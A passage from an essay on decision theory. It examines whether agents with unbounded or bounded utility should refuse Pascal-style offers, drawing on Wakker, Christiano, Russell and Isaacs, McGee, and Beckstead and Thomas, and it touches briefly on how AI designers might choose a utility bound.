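Wakker thinks the main fault is in P1, which requires the agent to rank every act. If utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite or undefined expected utility, and he knows of no sensible way to rank all of them. His alternative requires the agent to rank only a smaller collection of acts, which must include every act with finitely many outcomes and can include others if their expected utility is finite.

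Wakker's main tool is a condition called truncation-continuity. For example, if an act is better than a guarantee of 100 happy days, it must still be better after we reduce every outcome above some high enough ceiling to that ceiling. A matching condition covers bad outcomes. With such conditions, Wakker extends Savage's theorem to unbounded utility and relaxes only the completeness requirement.

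A comment under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example of what the smaller collection allows. An agent gives each planet in the universe a utility of 1 and assigns probability 2^-n to there being n planets. The universe's utility has no upper limit, but its expected utility is 2.

Agents can restrict themselves to lotteries with finite expected utility and still reason normally. A mixture of two such lotteries also has finite expected utility. If no outcome is worth less than 0, learning that an event with a probability of 1/100 has happened can multiply the expected utility by at most 100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs only mixtures of finitely many lotteries, so it still applies.

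The post's author objected that such an agent needs a very strange universal prior that penalizes large numbers. This is a serious problem for the agents in de Blanc's theorem, because none of their actions has a finite expected utility, so Wakker's restriction would leave them with nothing to rank.

The restriction also gives someone who refuses Freeman's offer less protection than it seems to. In the earlier example, the offer is real with a probability of 10^-30. If Freeman's god pays only the first 4 × 10^30 prizes, the offer has finitely many outcomes and is worth about two dollars. An agent with unbounded utility should buy this shortened offer if keeping the dollar is worth only a dollar. The full offer never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more. The agent can say that it has no preference between the full offer and its dollar, but it would be odd to buy the shortened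 offer and refuse the full one.

### A lottery that is better than itself

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a proof that doesn't assume the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. He noted that it closely resembles an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It needs three assumptions about preferences between lotteries:

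1. Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. Unbounded utilities: there is a starting outcome and an endless series of better ones, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent prefers a coin flip between the starting outcome and the next outcome in the series to a guarantee of the current one.
3. Dominance: if we replace every part of a lottery with something better, the result is a better lottery. This holds even if the lottery has infinitely many parts.

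For an agent that values n happy days at n, the starting outcome could be 0 days and the series 1, 3, 7, 15 days and so on. A coin flip between 0 and 3 days is worth 1.5 days on average, so the agent prefers it to 1 day for certain. The table shows the start of a lottery over these outcomes and a better replacement for each part.

| Probability | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 days | coin flip between 0 days and 1 day |
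| 1/4 | 1 day | coin flip between 0 and 3 days |
| 1/8 | 3 days | coin flip between 0 and 7 days |
| 1/16 | 7 days | coin flip between 0 and 15 days |

By dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one. But it gives one day with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, three days with probability 1/8, seven days with probability 1/16, and so on. It gives zero days with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. These are the original lottery's probabilities, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

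The contradiction depends on the table having no last row. If it stopped after four rows, the new lottery would include a 1/32 chance of 15 days that the old one lacked, and would be better. With infinitely many rows, each new prize fills the place of a prize from the row below.

Christiano also proved a version for agents for whom outcomes can be good or bad without limit. It needs only a weaker dominance condition, under which a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose a lottery gives one happy day with probability 1/2, three days of suffering with probability 1/4, seven happy days with probability 1/8, 15 days of suffering with probability 1/16, and so on.

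If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair has an average value of −1/3 of a day, so the lottery is worse than nothing. If we instead leave the first prize alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, each pair has an average value of +1/3 of a day. The first prize, a single happy day, is also better than nothing, so the whole lottery is better than nothing.

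An agent can escape these results by accepting dominance only for finitely many parts. One example is the agent in an earlier section that uses stochastic dominance to compare actions with infinite expected utility. Swapping one sure day for a coin flip between 0 and 3 days raises the chance of getting nothing, so the flip doesn't stochastically dominate the sure day. The agent therefore has no reason to rank the lottery above itself. Christiano found violations of dominance unattractive, though he later became more sympathetic to them. He pointed out that one way of violating dominance makes an agent with infinite expectations indifferent to an extra dollar in every possible world.

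The proof also assumes that two lotteries are equally good if they give each outcome the same probability. An agent could deny this and prefer the version with the extra coin flips. In *Preference for equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) study what unbounded utility requires when acts can have infinitely many outcomes. According to Russell and Isaacs, they show that unbounded utility conflicts with caring only about the probability of each outcome, given modest further assumptions. So an agent that keeps its unbounded utility in this way must sometimes care about how a game produces its prizes, even if the chances are identical.

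A commenter objected that Christiano had assumed preferences over every possible infinite lottery. Christiano agreed and thought someone with unbounded utility should reject this assumption. But he doubted that rejecting it would help much, because his own uncertainty about how many happy people there could be seemed to produce a divergent expected value, as the St. Petersburg game does.

Other readers suggested considering only finitely many outcomes in each decision. Christiano replied that his parents' choices in raising him affected what he would do in every decision he might ever face. If there are infinitely many such decisions, his parents already faced infinitely many possible outcomes. His example shows that the restriction is hard to apply consistently, but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible. A person could hold that there are only finitely many decisions anyone could face,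 but would then have to rule out Freeman's god.

### A game without a fair price

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what the St. Petersburg game is worth. They imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally. To her, a version of the game that pays nothing if it lasts more than n flips is worth n dollars. The full game always pays at least as much and sometimes more, so she values it at more than any finite number of dollars.

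Although the game is worth more than any finite sum, it isn't worth an infinite amount, because it always pays a finite sum. If Lin has something she values above every finite sum, such as true love, she would certainly regret exchanging it for the game.

Adding new kinds of value doesn't give every bet a value. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and we could imagine a coin worth that much. No imaginary coin could be worth the same as the St. Petersburg game, because it would have to be worth more than every finite sum and also not worth more than all of them, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, no surreal number can represent the value of Freeman's game if the agent also respects dominance.

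Russell and Isaacs don't think this alone makes Lin irrational. She can still have clear preferences between the game and other things. The lack of a price is mainly a problem for theories that try to give every option a utility. To show that Lin is irrational, they need a case in which her preferences harm her.

### McGee's casino

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee described a case in which a gambler with unbounded utility accepts infinitely many bets, each with a positive expected value, and is certain to lose. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and the gambler values every dollar equally.

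| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails comes on toss 1 | $9 if tails comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails comes on toss 2 | $21 if tails comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails comes on toss 3 | $45 if tails comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Each later bet continues the pattern. If the first tails comes on toss 1, the gambler wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it comes on toss 2, the gambler wins $9 and loses $10. If it comes on toss 3, the amounts are $21 and $22. The gambler loses a net dollar whatever the coin does, so the casino can collect it without tossing the coin. Yet the expected values in the last column add up to $2.

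*Trust in Bayes*, a forum post about this argument, notes that it works even if utility isn't proportional to money or anything else, as long as utility grows without limit. The mathematical problem, according to a comment under the post, is that the expected value of an infinite collection of bets can differ from the sum of their expected values. The two are equal if utility stays within fixed limits.

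A ceiling stops the casino from extending the series. If no gain can be worth more than $1,000 to the gambler, the casino has to stop at eight bets, because the eighth has a prize of $765 and the ninth would need one of $1,533. The eight bets together are worth almost $2.

Any finite number of bets is also a good deal for a gambler with unbounded utility. Someone who takes the first 20 will almost certainly lose a dollar but has about a one in a million chance of winning $3,145,725. A finite series leaves the last prize uncancelled, so the loss is certain only when the gambler takes infinitely many bets.

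McGee admitted that mortals can never make infinitely many bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes his reply that it would still be surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. The casino therefore tests whether a theory of rationality holds in every case, and it gives an ordinary person little reason to worry about unbounded utility.

Arntzenius and colleagues instead deny that the sure loss reveals any irrationality. They compare it to a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve to take as many as she likes. If she takes finitely many, she just eats them. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She does better to take each piece, whatever she does with the others, but it would be absurd to conclude that she should take them all. When someone has infinitely many offers, each can be worth accepting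 even if accepting all of them is not.

A gambler who has to decide on all the bets at once should therefore choose some large finite number. No number is best, because one more bet always adds a little value. If the bets come one at a time and the gambler can't commit to stopping, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that a perfectly rational gambler may take them all and lose, and they attribute the loss to this inability to commit.

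Eve's case also shows that McGee's argument doesn't apply only to unbounded utility. Suppose the pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the apple, the whole apple is worth 1, and expulsion costs 10. Eve's utility is then always between −10 and 1, but taking every piece leaves her with −9. If ending up worse off after infinitely many attractive choices made unbounded utility irrational, it would count against some bounded utility functions too.

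### A loss from a single trade

Russell and Isaacs describe a loss that doesn't require infinitely many bets. Lin has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus a ticket to another game, identical except that it uses a different coin, in exchange for hers. The trip costs $50. A new ticket plus $50 seems better to Lin than the ticket she has, so she goes.

Before knocking on the door, she learns that the other coin has come up heads on the fourth flip, so the new ticket is worth $16. The exchange would now give her $116. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result, so she could have known in advance that staying at home would leave her better off.

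Planning ahead doesn't always help her. In another version, the other person will tell Lin the result of her own game and then offer to exchange tickets if she pays $100. Lin knows that any result will disappoint her and that she will accept the offer, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have listened, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

Lin's choices violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It applies to a question with countably many possible answers, meaning that they could be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. If Lin would prefer the same option whichever answer she learned, she should prefer it now. Savage's P2 leads to the same principle for finite lists. Many decision theorists accept the finite version because people who violate it can choose a plan that is certain to be worse than another, or pay to avoid information.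 Russell and Isaacs argue that these reasons are just as good when the list is infinite. Even an ordinary question, such as what someone will see when they look out of a window, can have infinitely many possible answers.

This is harder to dismiss than McGee's casino. Eve has no best option, so any choice she makes leaves room for improvement, whereas Lin has a good option in staying at home. Arntzenius and colleagues could say that each of Lin's decisions was reasonable when she made it and that she only lacked a way to bind herself. But Russell and Isaacs point out that this defense would also excuse people who violate the finite principle.

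A commenter on a follow-up to Christiano's proof suggested that the sure-thing principle should exclude gambles that are better than all of their possible results. Lin's preferences would then no longer count as inconsistent, though she would still lose her $50. The argument for the exclusion is that an unplayed St. Petersburg game is better than any result a second, identical game could produce, so the principle ranks the first game above the second even though they are the same. It is unclear whether this discredits the game or the principle.

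Russell and Isaacs have doubts of their own and say they are "not sure what to think". They discuss an example from Arntzenius and colleagues in which Methuselah says he would prefer any positive chance of extra life to a certain dollar, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they lead to the same losses as Lin's. McGee, whose casino example counts against unbounded utility, also thought it "altogether unreasonable" to require a bound.

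### Infinite values without unbounded growth

Russell and Isaacs prove that the Countable Sure Thing Principle requires a condition they call Limitedness, but it doesn't strictly require bounded utility. An agent's preferences satisfy Limitedness if there is no endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from some fixed starting point. Freeman's prizes form such a series, so he couldn't construct his game for an agent who meets this condition.

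But Limitedness allows some things to be infinitely better than others. In one example, Maggie can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home. She always chooses the option with the highest chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. Ordinary numbers assigned to the three outcomes can't represent this, because she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. Her preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom but never lead to losses like Lin's.

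Russell and Isaacs represent preferences like hers with lists of bounded numbers. The agent compares the first number in each list and moves to the next only if those are equal, as a dictionary orders words. A list can be infinitely long, so there may be infinitely many levels of less important goods, but there must be a highest level.

Maggie is as vulnerable to Pascal's mugger as anyone with unbounded utility. She would give up the park for a one in 10^30 chance of the aquarium, provided her chance of going there was otherwise zero, so a mugger who knew her preferences would need to promise only one prize. The principle that rules out Freeman's game therefore still allows giving something up for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

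### From inconsistent preferences to a refusal

The arguments for a bound show, at most, that a consistent agent can't have unbounded utility and also rank every infinite lottery in a way that respects expected utility and dominance. An agent can avoid this combination by having bounded utility, but also by leaving some lotteries unranked, rejecting dominance for infinitely many cases or, like Maggie, rejecting continuity. It can also be inconsistent, as people often are. An observer therefore can't use these arguments to tell which kind of agent has refused the bet.

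The arguments are also a problem for the three-way claim, which depends on what counts as a well-defined utility function. If such a function must rank all infinite lotteries consistently, and the impossibility arguments are sound, then every agent, even an agent that sends Freeman its money, has either bounded utility or no well-defined utility function. The claim is then true of any agent that refuses, but we learn nothing new from the refusal.

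Suppose instead that a utility function only has to rank lotteries with finite expected utility. An agent can then have a well-defined, unbounded utility function, as Wakker's theorem allows. The impossibility arguments don't show that an agent who refuses the bet lacks such a function. An observer could learn more by offering only the first 4 × 10^30 of Freeman's prizes. That offer has finitely many outcomes, so the difficulties of infinite lotteries couldn't explain a refusal.

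## How a bounded agent refuses, and what boundedness costs

Bounded utility doesn't by itself make an agent refuse, because a bet with finite expected utility can still be worth more than a dollar.

Suppose an agent's present utility is u, its upper bound is B, and paying would cost it c units of utility. If the offer is real, which has probability p, the agent can gain at most B − u. If the offer is false, the agent loses c. When p is tiny, the agent therefore refuses if

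p × (B − u) < c

Let p be 10^-30 and the cost of paying be one unit. If the bound is a million units above the agent's present utility, even the best possible outcome adds only 10^-24 units to the expected utility of paying, so the agent refuses whatever the mugger promises. If the bound is 10^40 units above it, the mugger can promise 2 × 10^30 units, which is far below the bound but adds two units to the expected utility of paying, so the agent pays.

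The same agent would refuse Freeman's coin game, which would be worth only about 67 units to it even if the offer were certainly real. For the game to be worth a dollar, the bound would have to be around 2^(2 × 10^30) units away, as with the temporary ceiling for a logical inductor. To refuse a mugger who names one enormous prize, the agent needs a much lower bound.

If a mugger promises the best possible outcome to people who pay and also threatens people who refuse with the worst, the agent refuses only if p times the range of its utility, from the lower bound to the upper, is less than the utility it would lose by paying.

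### Where to put the bound

Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices, so a bound "a million units away" has meaning only relative to other things the agent values. If the best possible outcome is worth 10^15 dollars more than the present, the agent will give up a dollar for any chance of that outcome above one in 10^15, but not for a smaller chance of anything. People can therefore estimate their own bound by asking how small a chance of a reward, however large, would still be worth a dollar to them.

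In a forum discussion of the mugging, one participant said that he saw no principled way to choose the bound. A higher bound exposes the agent to more muggings, while a lower one makes it ignore good chances of enormous rewards. Another replied that there is no principled way to choose the rest of a utility function either. That answer is fair for someone describing preferences they already have, but an AI designer still has to choose a bound.

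The first participant also pointed out that many people think human extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous future. Anyone who agrees must set the bound far above the value of everyone now alive. If the future could contain 10^30 happy lives, an agent that values them at nearly 10^30 times one life would sacrifice a life for a 10^-29 chance of securing that future.

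A commenter under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raised a similar difficulty. A bound low enough to affect practical choices looks like scope insensitivity, the human tendency to care hardly more about many victims than about a few, while an astronomically high bound makes no practical difference. The post's author replied that his own bound is far above his hopes for humanity, but not wildly higher.

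He believes his utility is bounded because of introspection. When he imagines improving a utopia, each change seems to matter less than the one before, as if he were approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would never notice this, because each additional paper clip would be just as good as the last. His introspection is some evidence about his values, but it might only show the limits of his imagination. Another commenter found it persuasive but suspected that it partly reflects how quickly people get used to good things.

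The smallest chance a bounded agent will accept depends on the shape of its utility function as well as the position of the bound. The earlier agent gives n happy days a utility of n/(n + 1,000). When it has 1,000 days, it will give up one of them for a chance as small as about one in 2,000 at a sufficiently long life. When it has 999,000 days, it has reached 99.9% of its maximum utility, and it will give up a day for a chance of about one in a million. It has less left to gain, but the value of a day has shrunk by a larger factor. If its utility were 1 − 2^(−n/1,000) instead, the remaining gain and the value of a day would shrink by the same factor, and it would require a chance of about one in 1,440 however many days it had.

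### Timid, reckless or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only with probability 0.999. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Probability |
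|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 |

Each exchange looks excellent, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
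- Recklessness: for any certain payoff and any positive probability, however small, some larger payoff with that probability is better.
- Non-transitivity: some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The argument starts with any certain payoff. If the ranking isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty to any positive probability, however small. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble in the series is better than the certain payoff at the start, so the ranking is reckless.

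If an agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless about a good, its utility from that good has no upper bound. For such an agent, as for Bostrom's Pascal, some finite prize can always make up for a low probability. If an agent's utility is bounded, no prize can make up for a low enough probability, so the agent is timid.

Suppose such an agent gives n happy years a utility of n/(n + 1,000). It accepts the devil's first six exchanges, which leave it with a 99.4% chance of a million years. A million years is worth slightly more than 99.9% of the agent's maximum utility, so no number of extra years can make up for cutting the probability by another 0.1%. The agent therefore refuses the seventh exchange, and would do so even if the new ticket promised 10^50,000 years.

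Yudkowsky had already posed a similar problem, the Lifespan Dilemma, based on Wei Dai's argument that an agent whose utility grows without limit as its life gets longer would swap an 80% chance of a very long life for a minute chance of a sufficiently longer one. Yudkowsky reached that swap through a series of small steps. A person starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, a stranger will increase the number of years from N to 10^N and multiply the chance of survival by 0.999999. He then repeats the exchange for free. After about 2.3 billion exchanges, the chance of survival is one in 10^1,000. The stranger then offers to restore the original gamble for another penny, and a person who accepts has paid two cents to return to where they started.

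Valuing extra years less and less doesn't solve this. If utility is the logarithm of lifespan, the first exchange still raises it from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). An agent could use a measure that grows much more slowly, such as the number of tens in the tower of exponents. Each exchange would then add only one unit, and the agent would stop after about a million exchanges, when its chance of survival would be 29%. But the stranger goes on to offer far taller towers, and if utility is unbounded, some tower is always tall enough to make the agent accept.

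### What a timid agent turns down

On a timid theory, a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than one with a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas use this example to answer the defense that even a slight fall in the chance of an enormous payoff is a serious loss, since here the payoff was unlikely to begin with.

Suppose the organizers change the raffle so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. They change these numbers next to 100,000 and 998, and so on. Each change multiplies the likely result by ten and lowers the unlikely one by one life, so each seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 changes, a win saves 10^1,003 lives 99% of the time and nobody otherwise. The timid theory ranked such a raffle, with a 9.9% chance of saving a larger number, no higher than the original. A defender of the theory who accepts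 transitivity must therefore say that at least one change was not an improvement.

A person with bounded utility can also make strange choices at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life would take someone extremely close to their upper bound, and they must choose between two fair coin flips. The first gives them 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Multiplying the happy years by 10^70 adds almost nothing to their utility, so they could prefer the first flip to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

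These verdicts are hard to accept. They depend on large payoffs being near the ceiling, so a defender of bounded utility can avoid many of them by raising it. For example, suppose an agent gives n lives a utility of n/(n + 10^20). For choices involving up to ten billion lives, its utility is proportional to their number to within about one part in ten billion. If no other lives count toward its total, it still refuses to sacrifice one life for a 10^-30 chance of anything. But the higher ceiling also makes it sacrifice a life for a chance somewhat above 10^-20, if the payoff is large enough.

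### Lives that nobody can affect

Including other lives in the total creates another problem, because enough happy lives elsewhere could put an agent near its ceiling whatever it does. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories therefore let events in remote times and places dramatically affect what we should do here.

In their example, n happy lives exist with probability p in a galaxy we can't influence. We can either create n lives here with a much smaller probability q, or create N lives here with probability p. If N is a trillion times n, and p is a trillion times q, the larger project seems obviously better. But suppose the N lives would exist only if the distant lives do, and the n new lives only if the distant lives don't. According to a timid theory, the larger project is not better in some cases like this.

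We can check this with the utility function n/(n + 1,000), now applied to lives. Let n be 10^16, N be 10^28, p be 1/2 and q be 5 × 10^-13. If the distant lives exist, the agent's utility is already within about 10^-13 of its ceiling, so adding 10^28 more lives contributes at most 5 × 10^-14 to expected utility. Creating 10^16 lives in an otherwise empty universe raises utility from 0 to almost 1. Even at probability q, this contributes about 5 × 10^-13, which is ten times as much.

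The welfare of people who lived in the past causes the same trouble. Average utilitarianism judges outcomes by people's average welfare. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to it on the grounds that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children. A comment under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* credits Hayden Wilkinson with raising this "Egyptology objection" against bounded utility. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" to mean nearly the same thing as recklessness. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Wilkinson's "Indology argument" for fanaticism together with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about space and time.

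The objection even applies to muggings. The agent with utility n/(n + 1,000) won't give up one life for a chance of creating more if that chance is below about one in n + 1,000, however many lives it might gain. Suppose a mugger has a 5 × 10^-12 chance of creating as many happy lives as he likes, and he demands one life in exchange. If the agent believes that 100 billion happy lives have been lived so far, it refuses. If archaeologists then convince it that the number is a trillion, it accepts.

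A defender could choose 1 − 2^(−n/1,000) instead. Then a known number of lives elsewhere doesn't affect the choice, because it shrinks the agent's distance from its ceiling by the same factor for every option. An unknown number doesn't affect the choice either, if it is independent of how the options turn out. But the galaxy example still works, because there the two are linked. The function also has no lower bound if bad lives count as negative, so a mugger could threaten the agent with unlimited suffering.

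Unbounded utility has a related problem. In the 2023 version of his paper, Russell proves that no theory can at once respect stochastic dominance, ignore lives that a choice doesn't affect, and allow a large enough gain far away to make up for any loss nearby. Total utilitarians accept the last principle, so they have to give up dominance or let unaffected lives influence some choices. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a modest influence might be acceptable, but they object to bounded utility because under it unaffected lives can reverse a comparison as lopsided as the one between the two projects.

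The commenter who raised the Egyptology objection thought it might matter less in practice, because people usually add value gradually and can notice the returns diminishing. He was less confident that this held for decisions involving AI, where a single choice could add an enormous amount of value at once.

### An agent close to its ceiling

A reader of Freeman's post worried about an AI that learns the universe is much larger than it had thought. The AI might decide that it already has 99.999% of achievable utility, so expanding farther or living longer isn't worth a small risk of losing the utility it was already counting on.

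If the AI's utility is at 99.999% of its maximum, it can gain at most 0.001% of that maximum. It should therefore refuse any gamble with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of reducing its utility to zero, whatever the possible gain. Its designers might think a one in 50,000 risk well worth taking for a universe a billion times larger, in which case they gave it the wrong utility function.

But such an AI wouldn't become idle. Only the ratios between its possible gains and losses affect its choices, so it would still make any improvement whose gains exceeded its losses, however small both were. Another participant suggested that expanding would make the AI's existing achievements safer, and in that case it would expand.

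A commenter under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* feared "utility death", in which people who approach their maximum utility care less and less about each new thing until they are "jaded beyond all caring". But utility is not the same as enjoyment. Someone with bounded utility could enjoy their billionth happy day as much as their first. That day's small utility means only that they would take little risk to add it to the others.

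A bound on utility stops an agent from chasing remote rewards, but being near that bound can also make the agent give more weight to unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation hid terrible suffering. The citizens can either help everyone alive a little if the reports are true, or help only a few people if the reports are false. If the reports are true, the world is so near the upper bound that helping everyone adds almost nothing. Suppose it adds 10^-12 units of utility, while helping the few if the reports are false would add 10^-5. If the chance of a cover-up is one in a million, helping the few has an expected value of 10^-11, about ten times that of helping everyone, so the citizens devote their resources to the unlikely case.

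### Why someone might accept a ceiling anyway

The alternatives have serious drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent that also respects some weak dominance principles will be obsessed with infinite payoffs, preferring any positive chance of one to any certain finite reward. For example, such an agent prefers a one in 10^30 chance of some enormous finite number of happy years to 100 years for certain. An infinite number of happy years is better still, so the agent also prefers the same chance of infinite life to the 100 years. The same argument works for every positive probability and every finite payoff.

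In one thought experiment, a distant civilization is almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible. If its members were obsessed with infinity, they would probably still spend nearly all their resources looking for one instead of building an excellent finite utopia. Even when the obsession led to sensible choices, the reasons would be odd. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be that a longer life gives someone more time to discover a way to live forever. Agents with bounded utility avoid this problem, and they don't value a St. Petersburg game above every one of its possible results.

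An agent with bounded utility can also believe that each additional life saved matters as much as the first. A person could hold that saving 2,000 lives is twice as good as saving 1,000 and still have bounded utility because they are strongly averse to risk. In expected utility theory, utility has to rise with value but doesn't have to be proportional to it. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this is consistent, though they find the required degree of risk aversion implausible.

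Beckstead and Thomas don't choose between timidity and recklessness. They say their arguments could reasonably make someone more confident that "better than" is not transitive, although they aren't inclined to accept this. In the dissertation chapter from which the paper grew, Beckstead suggested using timid reasoning where it seems plausible and reckless reasoning where that seems plausible. He defended this as the best option for people with limited understanding, not as the correct theory. An agent that follows his suggestion would probably refuse Freeman's offer, but it would not be using one bounded utility function for all its decisions.

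### Doubts about one's own values

Another reader of Freeman's post argued that anyone who thinks there is even a tiny probability that their utility function is unbounded must multiply that probability by infinity. Beckstead and Thomas give a more careful version of this argument for people who are unsure which theory of value is correct.

They assume that the person and each theory rank gambles by expected utility. They also assume that if every theory the person takes seriously considers A at least as good as B, the person likes A at least as much as B, and prefers A if at least one of those theories considers it better. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If one of these functions is unbounded, and the others, even if bounded, also increase with the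 amount of the good in question, the sum is unbounded too.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.999999 to a utility function bounded at a million units above the present, and a weight of one in a million to an unbounded function that counts every happy life as one unit. A mugger asks for one unit and promises 10^40 happy lives, with a probability of 10^-30 that the promise will be kept. The unbounded function contributes 10^-6 × 10^-30 × 10^40 = 10,000 units to the expected utility of paying, so the person pays despite being almost certain of the low bound.

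The weights depend partly on how the person compares the two scales. Multiplying either function by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks options, so the functions alone don't determine how many units of one equal a unit of the other. But changing this exchange rate doesn't solve the problem. If the weight on the unbounded function is 10^-60 instead of 10^-6, the mugger only has to promise more than 10^90 lives.

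The person could instead change the exchange rate for each decision, so that the difference between the best and worst options is always one unit on both scales. The unbounded function would then contribute a millionth of a unit in favor of paying, against almost one unit for keeping the money. This person would refuse, but because the exchange rate would depend on the available options, their choices wouldn't follow from a single utility function.

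Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend the simpler rule of following whichever theory one finds most probable. Under this rule, the person in the example would act on the bounded function and refuse. The rule conflicts with Beckstead and Thomas's assumptions because it ignores the other theories even when the most probable one ranks the options equally. Beckstead and Thomas think their result may be a reason to give up those assumptions, though it may also be a reason to be reckless.

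This doubt need not affect every agent. A designer can give an AI a bounded utility function and no other. If the designer instead programs the AI to maximize a weighted sum that includes an unbounded function, the AI's utility is unbounded, even if nearly all the weight is on bounded functions.

### Choosing to become bounded

An AI with unbounded utility might have a reason to change its utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paper clips everywhere unless the AI hands over a few resources. If the threat is large enough, the AI will comply even if it assigns the threat a probability of only 10^-12. They suggest that the AI might therefore alter its utility function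 so that giving in to such threats no longer maximizes its utility.

They argue that an AI will usually want to make such a change only if it expects the change to produce better results by the standards of its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can observe at least part of its new function. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change, and a change kept secret would not deter anyone.

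The condition about the old utility function is hard to meet in a Pascal-style case. Suppose that each threat is to destroy 10^20 paper clips, has a probability of 10^-12 of being genuine, and can be averted by handing over one paper clip. The AI then loses an average of 10^8 paper clips for each threat it ignores. By its old standards, it gains from becoming immune only if this deters all but one in 100 million of the threats. If the AI thinks that some muggers would carry on regardless, the enormous stakes that make it give in would also make it reject the change.

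*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* mentions decision theories that tell an agent never to give in to threats, so that other agents gain nothing by making them. An agent that follows such a theory can keep its unbounded utility and still refuse. But the post admits to having no good way to deal with a mugger who makes threats for their own sake and doesn't care whether they work.

Deterrence is even less useful against Freeman, who promises a reward instead of making a threat. An AI that visibly stopped caring about enormous rewards might receive fewer false promises and save a few dollars. But it would also give up any chance of a reward from a god who was telling the truth, which would be a loss by its old standards.

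## Refusing without a coherent utility function

The commenter doubted that humans have utility functions, and thought this was probably why they hadn't paid Freeman. His phrase "no well-defined utility function" could mean that a person's preferences break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so that no utility function matches them. It could also mean that several utility functions match a person's preferences and nothing settles which one is theirs.

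### Broken axioms and unsettled facts

Someone can have definite preferences but no utility function. For example, a person might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Tea would then need a higher utility than coffee, coffee a higher one than juice, and juice a higher one than tea, which is impossible.

Suppose that someone ranks gambles on saving up to ten billion lives by the expected number saved, and has never thought about larger numbers. An unbounded utility function that assigns n to saving n lives fits these preferences. For practical purposes, the earlier bounded function, n/(n + 10^20), fits them too.

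Whether one of these functions is the person's own depends on what a utility function is. Buchak distinguishes two views in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. Realists think a utility function measures how much the agent values each outcome, which is a fact about the agent even if no choice reveals it. Constructivists think it only summarizes the agent's preferences, so the person above has a settled function only if they also have preferences about larger numbers.

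They might have such preferences without having thought about them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compares them. He points out that a calculator doesn't store the answer to every sum, but has a method for finding it. Someone with a similar method for comparing numbers of lives has a settled utility function, but someone whose answer would depend on their mood or the wording of the question does not.

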